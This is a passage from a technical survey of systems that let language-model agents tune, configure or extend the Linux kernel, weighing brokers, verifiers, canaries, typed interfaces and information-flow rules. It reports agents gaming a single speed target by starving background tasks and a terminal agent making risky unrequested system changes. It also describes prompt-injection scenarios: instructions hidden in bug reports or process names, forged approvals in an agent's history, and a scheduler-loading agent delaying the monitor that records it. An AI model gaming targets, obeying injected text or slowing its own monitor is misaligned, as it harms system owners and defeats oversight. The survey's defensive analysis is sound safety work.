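This makes a faulty scheduler far less dangerous than a faulty kernel module, but the automatic return catches only the worst failures. A scheduler that gave a database one short turn every 20 seconds would never trigger it, but the database would be useless. Even when the return works, 30 seconds is long enough for other servers to mark the machine as failed. Zheng and colleagues complain that their unassisted agent's scheduler had no fallback. They presumably mean one for schedulers that keep running but perform badly, since sched_ext already handles stalls.

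### SchedCP's path from draft to running scheduler

Zheng and colleagues then built SchedCP, a broker between the agent and the kernel's scheduler. The agent can read performance summaries, run profiling tools in a sandbox and search a library of existing schedulers, but it cannot load anything itself. A scheduler goes through these stages:

1. The kernel's eBPF verifier checks the program.
2. SchedCP's own static analysis looks for starvation and unfairness.
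3. The scheduler runs in a microVM, where SchedCP tests its correctness and speed. A crash there does not affect the host.
4. If the scheduler passes, SchedCP issues a signed deployment token.
5. SchedCP deploys it as a canary, meaning that only a small part of the system gets the change at first, and monitors the result.
6. If performance gets worse, a circuit breaker restores the previous arrangement.

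The token lets the agent work without root. The agent presents it as proof that a scheduler passed, and a privileged component loads the scheduler. For this to be secure, the token has to identify the exact program that SchedCP tested, and the agent must have no access to the signing key. Otherwise an agent could submit a harmless scheduler for testing and deploy a different one.

The canary stage is necessary because a microVM is a poor copy of a busy server. Scheduling faults often depend on the number of cores and on which programs compete for them. One of the two test machines had 86 cores, and a scheduler that runs well on a few virtual cores could still perform badly there.

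### Faster schedulers, untested checks

SchedCP's largest gains came from schedulers that people had already written. When Zheng and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, the agent first chose scx_rusty, which made the job 1.63 times as fast as under EEVDF, the default scheduler. It then switched to scx_layered, which made the job 1.79 times as fast. On schbench, a scheduling benchmark, the agent's first choice did worse than the default. After three rounds of refinement it settled on scx_rusty, which improved P99 latency (the time within which 99% of requests finish) by a factor of 2.11 and throughput by a factor of 1.60.

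An agent could have made all these choices from a fixed menu, without permission to load new code. The evidence for allowing new code is weaker in this experiment. The agent wrote a scheduler for eight batch workloads, each with 39 short tasks and one long one. The scheduler started the longest task first, which reduced average latency by 20%. On a server that keeps receiving long tasks, the same policy could leave short ones waiting indefinitely, so a good scheduler is safe only for certain workloads.

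SchedCP also cut the cost of writing a scheduler from $6 to $0.45, and the time from 33 minutes to 2.5. The results are not fully comparable, because the unassisted agent started from an empty folder and wrote a different scheduler, while SchedCP's agent had a library to copy from.

The evaluation measures how well the agent configures existing schedulers, how well it writes new ones, what this costs, and how much repeated refinement helps. It does not measure whether the checks catch bad schedulers. Zheng and colleagues report that every experiment produced a working scheduler or configuration, but not how many candidates the checks rejected or whether any harmful one got through. SchedCP's design is sensible, but these experiments don't show that it is safe.

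### A speed target that rewards starvation

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told to improve a single measure, such as a web server's response time, may write a scheduler that starves background tasks or delays system processes. This can happen without hostile intent, because such a scheduler meets the target the model was given.

Their system, MorphSched, therefore sets two conditions. It first runs the workload under EEVDF and records the main program's P99 latency, *L*₀, and the background programs' throughput, *T*₀. It then measures the same quantities, *L* and *T*, under the new scheduler and calculates two shortfalls:

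- Main program: max(0, (*L* − α*L*₀) / α*L*₀)
- Background: max(0, (ρ*T*₀ − *T*) / *T*₀)

The latency target is α times the original latency, and a scheduler must preserve at least a fraction ρ of the background work. MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if it meets both requirements.

If *L*₀ is 10 milliseconds and the background programs complete 1,000 jobs a second, then with α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.85 a scheduler must reduce latency to at most 8 milliseconds and still complete at least 850 background jobs a second. A scheduler that reaches 5 milliseconds but completes only 600 jobs a second has a background shortfall of 0.25, so MorphSched rejects it despite its low latency.

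This is a better defence than the 30-second limit, but it measures only total background work. If ten background programs each do a tenth of the work, a scheduler could almost stop one of them and still keep 90% of the total. An administrator who depends on one program, such as a backup or security monitor, would need a separate minimum for it.

Zhang and colleagues tested MorphSched on 120 combinations of machine, workload and competing program. Its schedulers improved the main measure by an average of 26.5% over EEVDF, and by as much as 87.3%. All of them compiled, passed the verifier and stayed stable throughout the benchmarks without manual edits. This is much stronger evidence than SchedCP's that models can write useful schedulers. It is less clear how these schedulers compare with those written by experts. Zhang and colleagues call MorphSched's schedulers competitive in selected comparisons,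 but also claim that such schedulers can consistently match or outperform the experts' work. Where an existing scheduler does about as well, choosing it from a menu would give much of the same benefit with less risk.

### What passes the eBPF verifier

Every scheduler in these experiments had to pass the eBPF verifier. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists six properties that eBPF is meant to guarantee, none of which concerns the quality of a scheduling policy. They are memory safety, correct data types, termination, the release of locks and other resources, no undefined behaviour such as division by zero, and no overflow of the kernel's small stack.

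The six properties protect the kernel from programming errors that would crash or hang it. Jia and colleagues describe this as a non-adversarial model, in which a trusted person with root privileges installs the program. An agent that has read an attacker's web page does not fit that assumption, even if its process has the required capability.

The verifier also accepts some programs that do harm it is meant to prevent. *Heimdall* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to convert eBPF programs to Rust, and describes nine classes of bug that the verifier accepts on Linux 6.8. With Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found nine such bugs in real programs, and developers have acknowledged and fixed eight.

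The worst of the nine was in a program that reports file names. The program copied a fixed number of bytes for each name, even when the name was shorter, so it passed about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to an ordinary process. This memory included addresses that reveal where the kernel's code is loaded, a location Linux randomises to make attacks harder. The verifier had confirmed that the destination was large enough, but it could not determine where the name ended.

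Lim and Han concentrated on errors in how the eBPF verifier tracks memory bounds. A newer study, *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider collection of failures, drawn from public vulnerability records, kernel fixes and the reports of an automated bug finder. Most of these failures occurred while programs were running, for instance when two parts of the kernel used an object at once or one part released it too early. Flaws in the verifier, or in the compiler that turns eBPF into machine code, were less common.

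A better verifier would therefore leave most of these bugs in place. Isolating a program while it runs might help, but Lim and Han's version does not cover kernel objects that the program reaches through pointers from helper functions. Their version would probably protect a scheduler less than a packet filter, because a scheduler works mainly with the kernel's own records of processes.

The verifier also rejects safe programs. Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that developers had made only to get safe code accepted, nine of them because of bugs in the verifier. Agents run into the same problem. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model trying to satisfy the verifier tends to add redundant checks, which slow a scheduler that the kernel may call thousands of times a second. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an agent did something dangerous, and repeated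 attempts to pass the verifier are normal behaviour.

### Typed requests in TuxBot

An agent that adjusts settings doesn't need to load code. Before building a broker for such agents in *TuxBot*, Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a terminal and asked it to tune a database benchmark. The agent took processor cores offline, changed the disk scheduler, switched the machine to a different tuning profile and greatly raised the share of memory that may hold data not yet written to disk. Raising that share can increase the amount of work lost in a power failure.

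TuxBot's model proposes values for kernel settings in a structured reply but never writes to the kernel. A validator checks that each setting is on the current list and that its value is permitted, then writes the values. If a write fails, the previous configuration stays in place, and TuxBot restores the original settings when the session ends. TuxBot also records the model's reason for each change, which would help an investigator.

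The standard list has eight settings. Four control the timing of the CPU scheduler, two set the processor's minimum and maximum speed, one limits how deeply idle cores sleep, and one controls how long the kernel polls for network packets. This list does not allow any of the terminal agent's four changes. Tests on three workloads use a longer list of 41 settings.

Liargkovas and colleagues ran 13 workloads and changed settings while each was running. A fast model proposed a change every few seconds, and a slower one periodically revised the strategy. Together they cost about $0.20 a session. The researchers compared TuxBot with several conventional tuners. The strongest was MLOS, which treats each setting as a number and searches for combinations that improve a score.

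On average, TuxBot ended 72.5% better than the default settings and MLOS ended 31.9% worse. The headline claim that TuxBot outperforms MLOS by 153% comes from dividing 1.725 by 0.681, which gives about 2.53. Most of that gap comes from two workloads on which MLOS failed badly. Without them, TuxBot was 87.2% better than the defaults and MLOS was 50.5% better, which reduces TuxBot's advantage to about 24%.

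The gain over the default settings is also uneven. On two databases, Masstree and Silo, TuxBot cut P99 latency from about 23 milliseconds to just over 1. Based on the published figures for each workload, the gain on the other eleven averages only about 10%, so a typical server is unlikely to run 72% better.

### Why permitted values can still cause a collapse

MLOS's failures on two workloads are more informative about safety than the averages. On Xapian, a search engine, P99 latency is about 49 milliseconds with the default settings. MLOS raised it above 80 seconds, while TuxBot reduced it to 39 milliseconds. On Memcached, a cache, MLOS raised latency to about eight times the default, and TuxBot left it almost unchanged.

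All the tuners chose from the same settings and values and sent their changes through the same typed interface, so the interface did not prevent the collapses. TuxBot avoided them because its model proposed better combinations. If an attacker misled that model, it could presumably propose the same combinations as MLOS.

In one Memcached run, MLOS set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum. A broker could easily refuse that, but other harmful combinations of settings were not contradictory. For example, MLOS combined very long scheduler turns with aggressive network polling, which makes little sense for a service that must respond within a millisecond or two. Liargkovas and colleagues doubt that hand-written rules could cover such cases, because the bad combinations depend on the hardware and workload.

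The researchers also had the model narrow the ranges. It spent ten rounds removing values that looked unpromising and then handed the search to MLOS. Averaged over the eleven workloads that had not collapsed, the gain over the default settings rose from 50.5% to 63.9%, although this version beat MLOS alone on only five of them. Xapian and Memcached still collapsed. The test doesn't rule out that an expert could choose safer ranges than the model did.

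With Xapian, the service also may not recover after the old setting is restored. Under a bad setting, requests arrive faster than the server can answer them, and the queue may grow too long for it to clear. Liargkovas and colleagues found that the conventional tuners stayed trapped in this state for the rest of the session. Besides restoring the setting, a broker might have to turn away new requests or restart the service, and TuxBot's validator does neither.

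While TuxBot searched, performance was worse than the default in 16.9% of its five-second measurement periods, compared with 28.8% for MLOS. These figures exclude the two workloads that collapsed under other tuners. Such drops in performance may be acceptable on a test server, but a hospital or an exchange might reasonably refuse to let any agent experiment on a live machine.

### Choosing options before the kernel is built

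In another group of experiments, models choose the options for compiling a kernel. Linux has more than 18,000 of these options, and many depend on each other. The agent outputs a configuration file, so it needs no privilege on the machine that will run the kernel.

*TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to choose these options, rewarding correct answers and better expected performance. A configuration counted as valid if the kernel compiled and started. Training raised the share of valid configurations from 58.4% to 93.8% for a model with seven billion parameters. The trained model improved the overall score on UnixBench, a set of operating-system tests, by 5.6% over the default configuration.

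One of the base model's mistakes was turning off `CONFIG_FILE_LOCKING`, which supports the locks that stop two programs from changing the same file at once. A kernel without this option can still compile and start, so the validity test alone might not catch the mistake. A database that relies on those locks could fail or damage its files.

The performance reward has a similar weakness. Compiling and testing a kernel for every attempt would have taken too long, so the reward during training was based on another language model's estimate of the likely gain. The final benchmarks, however, are real measurements.

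Lin, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *BYOS*, instead gave an existing model a structured map of the kernel's options, their dependencies and their likely effects. They ran BYOS ten times on Ubuntu and compared it with AutoOS, an earlier system that also uses a language model:

| Result of ten runs | AutoOS | BYOS |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel did not compile | 3 | 1 |
| Kernel compiled but did not start | 2 | 1 |
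| Kernel ran, but scored below the default | 4 | 3 |
| Kernel ran and scored above the default | 1 | 5 |

Each of BYOS's headline gains, from 7.1% on Ubuntu to 155.4% on openEuler, is the best result from at least 30 runs. Reporting the best run is fair for a search that keeps only its best result, but an agent that installed its first attempt would have made the Ubuntu machine slower or unusable about half the time.

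On openEuler, the score for system calls rose from 123 to 1,643, far more than on Ubuntu. This may be because the new kernel left out debugging or security checks that run on every call. Removing such checks raises the benchmark score, so an administrator should compare the old and new configuration files before installing the faster kernel.

Build options are nevertheless a good task to delegate. The agent can compile and test a hundred kernels in virtual machines, where a kernel that doesn't boot wastes only a few minutes. Most of the danger is in installing the kernel, which the agent doesn't have to do. A person or a broker can first review a single configuration file, and can keep the old kernel in the boot menu.

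### Three places to put the limit

These systems limit what values the agent can give a setting, what type of program it may load, or under what conditions its changes go live.

| Limit | What it excludes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Range of a setting | Other settings and extreme values | Permitted values that work badly together |
| Type of program | Programs that fail the verifier or attach elsewhere in the kernel | A scheduler that starves processes or slows the machine |
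| Conditions of deployment | Changes that do measurable harm in a trial | Harm that nobody measures, that appears later or that outlasts the reversal |

A range works best for one setting, because an administrator can test both ends and a few values between them. Such testing becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. If each of TuxBot's eight settings had ten possible values, there would be 100 million combinations, and measuring each for five seconds would take almost 16 years. A broker could reduce the problem by letting only one or two settings differ from their defaults at a time, though the agent might then miss the best combinations.

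An agent restricted to loading one type of program may still have more authority than it appears to have. A scheduler cannot open files or send network traffic, but it controls when almost every ordinary process runs. An agent that can load only schedulers could therefore delay the monitor that records its actions, perhaps by 20 seconds at a time. Giving the monitor a real-time priority would prevent this, since sched_ext does not schedule real-time processes. Letting the agent choose only from reviewed schedulers would avoid most of the risk.

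Conditions of deployment can catch faults that nobody predicted, which neither of the other limits can do, but only if they measure the right thing. At one point in the Memcached run, throughput was within half a percent of its target while P99 latency was about ten times its normal value. A circuit breaker that monitored only throughput would not have tripped. Hardware counters are not a reliable substitute for latency either. When MLOS tuned a PostgreSQL database to improve instructions per cycle or cache misses, latency was twice as bad as when it tuned for the database's latency directly.

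The agent should not supply the measurements that decide whether its change stays. SchedCP itself measures performance after deployment, but one of its agents updates the performance records in the scheduler library. Later sessions use those records to choose schedulers, so a misled agent might be able to make a bad scheduler look good.

The three limits cover different faults, and a broker can combine them. For a single memory setting, it may be enough to set a tested range and save the old value. A new scheduler needs the verifier, a trial and a monitored rollout, because no simple range describes what it will do. Automatic reversal adds little when a change could do immediate and permanent harm, such as installing a kernel that corrupts a file system, so those changes need a trial on a disposable machine.

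### Testing the checks themselves

A benchmark measures the schedulers and settings that an agent chose to submit. To measure a broker's safety, researchers would need to submit faulty ones on purpose and count how many each stage stops. They could include a scheduler that starves a single process, or one that fails only after an hour. They would also need to submit good schedulers, since a broker that rejected everything would stop every faulty one.

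Such a test would have to be fairly large. If none of *n* independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Even if each of MorphSched's 120 combinations counted as an independent trial, the absence of instability would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. At that rate, a company that let agents deploy a new scheduler on 1,000 servers every day could see about 25 failures a day. The benchmarks also cannot reveal faults that take longer to appear than the benchmarks run.

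The published results for SchedCP and TuxBot don't include tests with an attacker, but SchedCP is probably more exposed. TuxBot's model sees mainly measurements, setting names and its own earlier notes, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. SchedCP's agent starts with process names and commands and can then read files, so anyone who can start a process on the machine can give the model text to read. A useful experiment would include in a process name an instruction to starve the backup service, then record whether the agent writes such a scheduler and, if it does, which stage of the broker rejects it.

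## Experiments: system interfaces built for plans written by a model

SchedCP and TuxBot put a broker in front of the existing Linux interface. Two other prototypes give the model a new interface in which each operation has its own checks. IntentOS builds this interface into the Linux kernel, while Agent libOS builds it into an ordinary program running above the kernel.

### IntentOS and smaller kernel operations

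When a shell starts a command with `fork` and `execve`, `fork` duplicates the record of the shell's memory and `execve` then discards the duplicate. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that this duplication takes about 79% of `fork`'s time. An older alternative, `vfork`, shares the memory instead, but the parent has to wait until the child has finished with it.

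A dedicated system call could avoid both problems, but Linux adds new calls slowly. Nearly 40% of those added since version 2.6 took more than 400 days to go from proposal to inclusion. Programs also combine system calls in too many ways for each combination to have its own call.

IntentOS splits existing system calls into smaller kernel operations, called micro-syscalls, and has a language model arrange them into plans. To create a process, for example, a plan sets up a context, copies the parent process, records the child's process ID, wakes the child and cleans up. An option on the copying step determines whether parent and child share memory.

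### From a request to a stored plan

A program submits a request in ordinary English, with a separate list of values. The request might be to copy the file in position 1 to the name in position 2, and the list would hold the two names. IntentOS then works as follows:

1. If the program gives the number of a stored plan, the kernel runs that plan immediately with the new values.
2. Otherwise, the kernel sends the request to a helper outside the kernel, which passes it to the model along with descriptions of the available operations.
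3. The model returns a plan, which may contain branches and loops. The plan refers to values by their position in the list.
4. A verifier checks that every loop ends.
5. The kernel runs the plan, checks each operation as it comes, and stores the plan for later use.

The model's first plan uses only complete system calls. If programs use the plan often, the model can later rewrite it with micro-syscalls to make it faster.

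The stored plans make the design usable. A request to start a new program took about 56 seconds when the model had to plan it and 4.56 milliseconds with a stored plan. In ash, a small command shell, the optimised plan cut the delay in launching background jobs by up to 17.55% compared with the usual system calls.

Storing plans also preserves mistakes, because a wrong plan runs again every time a program asks for it. But a person can review a stored plan once, which is easier than reviewing every command an agent writes. IntentOS lets a developer request a plan without running it and correct stored plans later. An administrator who relied on that review would need to stop the model from rewriting the plan afterwards.

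### What the kernel checks

IntentOS checks an operation's arguments in up to six ways before the operation runs. These checks are modelled on those in existing system calls.

| Check | Example of a request it should refuse |
|---|---|
| Pointers from the program | An address inside the kernel's own memory |
| Existence | A process that has already ended |
| Length, offset and overflow | A size so large that adding to it wraps round to a small number |
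| Permission, capability and ownership | Killing another user's process |
| Resource limits | One more process than the user's limit allows |
| Flags | Two options that contradict each other |

A plan receives a handle to a kernel object, never the object's address. The kernel translates the handle into the object, much as it uses a file descriptor to find an open file. Handles also help the kernel track what it must release if the plan fails.

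Kernel code holds locks while it changes data that other code might use. Every micro-syscall must also release its locks before it returns, even if it fails. Otherwise a plan could take a lock in one step and never reach the step that releases it, leaving other programs waiting forever.

The lock rule makes it harder to split a system call safely. An ordinary system call can check an object and change it under a single lock. If one micro-syscall checks the object and a second changes it, another process can alter the object in between, so the second call has to repeat the check.

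When an operation fails, IntentOS stops the plan, releases the resources it allocated, undoes the failed operation's internal effects and returns an error. Wang and colleagues describe this all-or-nothing behaviour for each micro-syscall, not for the whole plan, so a plan that failed on its twentieth file deletion would presumably leave the first nineteen files deleted.

The verifier has much less to check than the eBPF verifier. A plan contains only calls to kernel operations, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the plan's memory accesses. It confirms that each loop ends, though possibly after a very long time, by checking the loop's starting condition and the rule by which it advances. The plan must state both separately from the operations' arguments.

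### Does safety depend on the model?

Wang and colleagues claim that the kernel's safety doesn't depend on whether the model is correct. They have good reason to aim for this, because any program can call the micro-syscalls directly, in any order, and one of IntentOS's entry points accepts a complete plan from the program without involving a model. The kernel therefore has to withstand plans from attackers, and a confused model should be no more dangerous than an attacker. Linux already treats ordinary system calls as potentially hostile.

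But these safety checks aim only to stop a plan from crashing the kernel, corrupting its data or exceeding the calling program's rights. Suppose a user asks the model to delete the temporary files in a build directory, and its plan also deletes the source code. The plan passes every check because the user owns both sets of files. A program running as root has even less protection from a bad plan, because the permission check blocks very little for root.

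The accuracy test is the main evidence on whether plans do what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues gave four models 31 requests concerning memory, files and communication. The models were right 98.38% of the time on average when they arranged complete system calls into plans, but only 66.74% of the time when they received kernel source code and had to write a new system call for each request.

This is a good argument for having models combine existing operations instead of writing kernel code. It applies less to the faster plans, which use micro-syscalls, because the test did not include them and the paper reports no accuracy figure for them. Even at 98.38% accuracy, about one plan in 62 is wrong.

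No experiment in the paper tests a hostile or deliberately faulty plan. The evaluation covers accuracy, speed and compatibility with four versions of Linux, so the safety claim depends on the design and on the new code having no serious bugs.

A lot of new code must be trusted, including the micro-syscalls, the code that runs plans, the handles, the rollback, the loop verifier and the privileged channel to the helper. The micro-syscalls are probably the riskiest part. Linux developers wrote the underlying functions for callers inside the kernel, which could be relied on to have completed the earlier steps. Once any program can call the micro-syscalls in any order, each one has to check what its caller used to guarantee. A missing check would expose the kernel to every program on the machine, including programs that never use a model.

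Handles and rollback both depend on releasing kernel objects at the right time, and mistakes in doing so have already caused failures in eBPF. The underlying functions also differ between kernel versions, so developers would have to adapt and recheck the micro-syscalls as Linux changes.

IntentOS could also weaken existing limits. A seccomp filter would check the call that submits a plan but not the operations inside it, so a filter that refuses `mount` might not stop a plan from mounting a disk. LSM hooks would still work if they are inside the functions that the micro-syscalls run, which depends on where the developers divided the original system call. Until someone has tested this, an administrator who depends on seccomp should block the new calls for agents.

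### Agent libOS: new tools without new authority

A library operating system provides services such as files and processes from a library that runs above the host's kernel. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to agents that change after deployment. These agents install skills (packages of instructions and tools), write their own tools, start child agents and save their state.

In many harnesses, the model can use any tool on its list, so adding a tool also adds authority. Agent libOS separates the two. Zhang's rule is that letting the model see more actions must not by itself give it more authority over existing resources. An agent can still receive rights over a new object it creates, and the host can deliberately grant it more authority.

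The runtime, which is the program that carries out the agent's requests, admits a request *r* from an agent process *p* only if six conditions all hold:

OpAdmit(*p*, *r*) = live(*p*) ∧ cap(*C*, *r*) ∧ ceiling(*M*, *r*) ∧ policyOrHuman(*p*, *r*) ∧ budget(*p*, *r*) ∧ primitive(*r*)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The conditions are:

- **live:** the process is still active.
- **cap:** the process holds a capability for this operation on this resource. These capabilities resemble object capabilities more than Linux's flags, because each covers a particular resource and may expire or allow only a fixed number of uses.
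- **ceiling:** the operation falls within *M*, the limits that the host set for the current task.
- **policyOrHuman:** a fixed rule or a person approves the operation.
- **budget:** enough of the process's allowance remains, for example of tool calls or processor time.
- **primitive:** the request goes through the runtime function that actually touches the resource, and that function checks exactly which resource it is.

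For example, an agent may have a lasting capability to upload code to the company's repository, but its current task allows only reading. If the agent writes itself an upload tool, the tool loads but the upload fails. Even if the user clicked "approve", which would be enough in a typical harness, the upload would still fail because approval cannot replace a missing condition.

The ceiling works this way only if the host writes one. Otherwise, the runtime creates a default record that does not restrict what the host grants later.

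### A separate check on information

An agent with the right to upload code could also upload a private key. Agent libOS therefore checks the data separately from the operation. It labels data with an owner, a sensitivity level and a trust level. When an agent combines several sources, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust of any source, even if the model appears not to have used one of them.

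The host keeps a registry of recipients, with a limit on how sensitive the data sent to each one may be. By default, unlisted recipients can receive only data of normal sensitivity. The model can't change these limits by describing a web address as trusted. It also can't remove a label by passing the data through a child agent, because labels stay with messages between agents.

For some sensitive transfers, a person can approve a single release. The approval covers only one exact set of data, one recipient and the current versions of the source files, so an agent cannot get approval for a harmless report and then send a different one. The data keeps its label after the release.

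An operation can also require a minimum level of integrity in the data it uses, and no release overrides that requirement. A broker for kernel settings could use this to reject values that come from a web page. But because labels accumulate, an agent that had read one untrusted log might be unable to change any setting. A fresh agent that receives only the measurements it needs would avoid this problem, if the measurements come from a trusted source.

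### Keeping records from becoming authority

Agent libOS records requests, approvals and outcomes, but none of these records can satisfy an admission condition. If a user approved one upload yesterday, the log entry does not permit another today. Restoring an agent from a saved state does not bring back a capability that the host has since withdrawn. This matters because an attacker may have placed a false approval in the summary an agent reads of its own history. Even if the model treats that approval as real, the runtime checks the live capabilities before allowing the action.

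Operations outside the runtime's own database, such as running a command or uploading code, go through three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The runtime checks the request, reserves any capability that has a limited number of uses, and records what it is about to do.
2. **Dispatch.** It checks again that nothing relevant has changed, then performs the operation.
3. **Settle.** It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, and charges the budget.

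If the runtime crashes after dispatching an operation, it may have no record of whether the operation took place. It then marks the outcome unknown and does not repeat the operation. A receipt from the outside service can show what happened, if the service supports receipts. The same caution would suit kernel changes. If an agent's request to restart the machine succeeded before the runtime could record it, a system that automatically repeated requests with no recorded outcome could restart the machine repeatedly.

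An administrator with direct access to the database can alter these records, and even a complete record of an action does not show that the action was sensible.

### What the Agent libOS tests cover

Zhang ran 33 tasks that attempted both permitted and forbidden actions, all chosen by a script rather than a model. The tests compared the full Agent libOS runtime with two simple tool wrappers and with versions of the runtime that each lacked one protection.

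| Version | Tasks that passed the safety test | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct tool wrapper | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Agent libOS without separation between agents' private data | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Agent libOS without narrower rights for child agents | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
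| Agent libOS without approval at the operation itself | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |

The full runtime also never refused a permitted action. Zhang built the wrappers for comparison, so their poor results don't measure any commercial product. In the last row, removing approval at the operation itself made one task fail but allowed no unauthorised effect, so these tests give no evidence that this check prevents harm. Another check may have blocked the same attempts, or the tasks may never have depended on the approval check.

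A second test used a real model in 12 runs, three for each of four kinds of work: maintaining a code repository, handling a refund on a website, comparing research sources and analysing data. The refund and research tasks contained injected instructions. All 12 runs passed the safety test and completed the task.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, since 12 independent successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. The runs used only one model, and no attacker adjusted the injected text after seeing it fail. Zhang also tested crashes at six points, and the system recovered each time. Zhang makes no claim about speed.

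### Where the runtime's control ends

Agent libOS runs in an ordinary Python process and is not a kernel sandbox. If the host authorises a shell or another native program, that program can act with the host user's authority outside the runtime's checks.

Checking the text of a command is not enough to make the code-management tool Git safe, because Git can run other programs through its configuration. Agent libOS instead offers a fixed set of Git operations on one repository, turns off Git's automatic scripts and refuses configurations that call outside programs. Before a change, the agent must also present a token showing which state of the repository it last saw, and the runtime refuses if the repository has changed since then. An agent with a general shell could avoid all these restrictions by running Git directly. A kernel broker could use a similar check, lowering `vm.swappiness` to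 30 only if the setting still has the value that the agent read.

None of the built-in operations is designed for changing kernel settings. An administrator could register the `vm.swappiness` broker as an outside service, so that Agent libOS controls which agents may call it and the broker checks which values are allowed. Landlock and seccomp would then have to stop the agent's other programs from bypassing both.

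*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes to turn each tool's permissions into a list of allowed files and network destinations, which eBPF programs would enforce on the tool and all its child processes. This could confine a malicious native program that Agent libOS would have to trust once it started. However, the design's trusted part includes language-model classifiers that help decide which inputs reach the agent and which actions go ahead, so an attacker who misled a classifier could weaken the protection. Agent libOS also has a classifier, but it is optional, off by default and unable to grant a missing permission. Zou and colleagues have not yet published thorough measurements of security or speed, so *AgentKernel* remains mainly a design.

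### From a working prototype to real use

IntentOS and Agent libOS show that their designs can be built. IntentOS also gives some idea of the slowdown: running a stored plan adds at most about 7% of the total time, while a new request takes far longer. The effort needed to maintain IntentOS's kernel code and the slowdown from Agent libOS's checks remain unknown.

We can learn little from the tests about how either system would work for people who did not design it. Agent libOS did not refuse any permitted action, but Zhang defined both the tasks and the permissions. An administrator who has to guess the permissions might grant too much after repeated refusals. A trial with administrators could measure how often this happens.

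Attackers can also search for cases that the developers did not consider. A useful first step for IntentOS would be to run millions of random plans on a kernel built to detect memory errors, as kernel developers already do with ordinary system calls. This could find crashes and corrupted data with fairly little effort. Finding a missing permission check would take more work, because a plan that reads another user's file may run without any error.

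## Experiments: tying kernel decisions to the agent's task

The kernel can check whether a process may open a file, but not the purpose of the access. Suppose a project's `config.yaml` contains a database password. On Monday a user asks an agent to repair the database connection, so the agent opens the file, corrects it, and connects to the company's code-hosting site to upload the change. On Tuesday the agent reads a bug report in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to collect passwords. It opens the same file, connects to the same site, and posts the password in a public comment. On both days the kernel receives an `openat` call with the same path and a `connect` call with the same address, from a process with the same user ID and capabilities.

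A rule applied to one call at a time has to treat the two days alike, which is why Zhao and colleagues call operations such as `open` and `connect` neutral in isolation.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, lists three clues the kernel does have: which process opened the file, which processes it descends from, and where its output goes. Earlier events are another clue. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a status report with `curl`, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same `curl` command again. A monitor that has recorded the copy can allow the first upload and refuse the second. But such a record would not distinguish Monday from Tuesday, because the agent read the password file before connecting on both days.

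### Kernel checks as a backstop

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that kernel checks cannot judge intent on their own. AARM is a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It sorts actions into four classes:

- Actions to refuse in all circumstances, such as deleting a production database.
- Actions that are normally fine but don't fit the session, such as emailing an outsider just after reading customer records.
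- Actions that are normally refused but that the user clearly asked for, such as deleting records after a request to clean up test data.
- Actions to postpone because nobody can yet tell, such as changing credentials outside a maintenance window.

Errico rates a kernel monitor as the hardest of four designs to bypass and thinks it handles the first class well. For the other classes, it would need the user's request, which it doesn't have. AARM therefore does not let a vendor claim compliance from kernel checks alone, and treats them as a backstop to software closer to the agent. The AgentKernel design by Zou and colleagues combines the two layers, so even if the check on intent produces a wrong list of resources, the kernel still restricts the tool to that list.

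Errico is right that the kernel has no access to the request, but a kernel monitor can detect some combinations of actions that break a policy, which the AARM specification denies. Several prototypes do this for Errico's own example, reading and then sending, although they do it bluntly, by refusing every connection after the read. The layer that judges intent has weaknesses too, since it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. AARM suggests measuring how far each action has drifted in meaning from the original request, but as a specification it offers no evidence of how well that works.

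### ActPlane: project rules in the kernel

Many developers already use instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` to tell agents what they should and should not do. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected these files from 64 popular projects and found 1,361 rules. About 17% concern only how the agent reasons or communicates, and 38% require checking a file's contents. The other 607 (45%) concern events that the kernel can observe. Some of these involve a single event, such as pushing code to the main branch, while others depend on the order of events, such as running the tests before committing a change.

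These rules usually leave out something that the kernel would need, such as which command runs the tests. Of the rules that depend on several events, 95% make sense only to someone who knows the project or the current task. The agent has already read the project, so ActPlane has an agent translate each rule into a small policy language. An administrator could use that language for an agent that tunes memory settings:

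```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule save-before-tuning:
  block write "/proc/sys/vm/**" if AGENT
  unless after exec "save-settings" exits 0
  since write "/proc/sys/vm/**"
  because "Run save-settings first."
```

The first line puts a label called AGENT on any process that runs the program `claude`. The rule blocks a labelled process from writing a memory setting unless `save-settings` has finished successfully since the last such write. Without the `since` line, saving once at the start of the session would satisfy the rule permanently.

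A compiler turns the rules into compact tables, and an eBPF program in the kernel checks events against these tables as they happen. The program records earlier events as labels on processes, files and network addresses. A new process gets its parent's labels, a file gets the labels of any process that writes to it, and a process gets the labels of any file it reads. If a process reads a file of secret keys and later tries to connect to the internet, it still has that file's label, so a rule can block the connection. Researchers call this approach information-flow control because its rules cover where data may go as well as who may open a file.

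A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" stops an operation at an LSM hook before it happens, "kill" ends the process just after the operation, and "notify" only sends a message.

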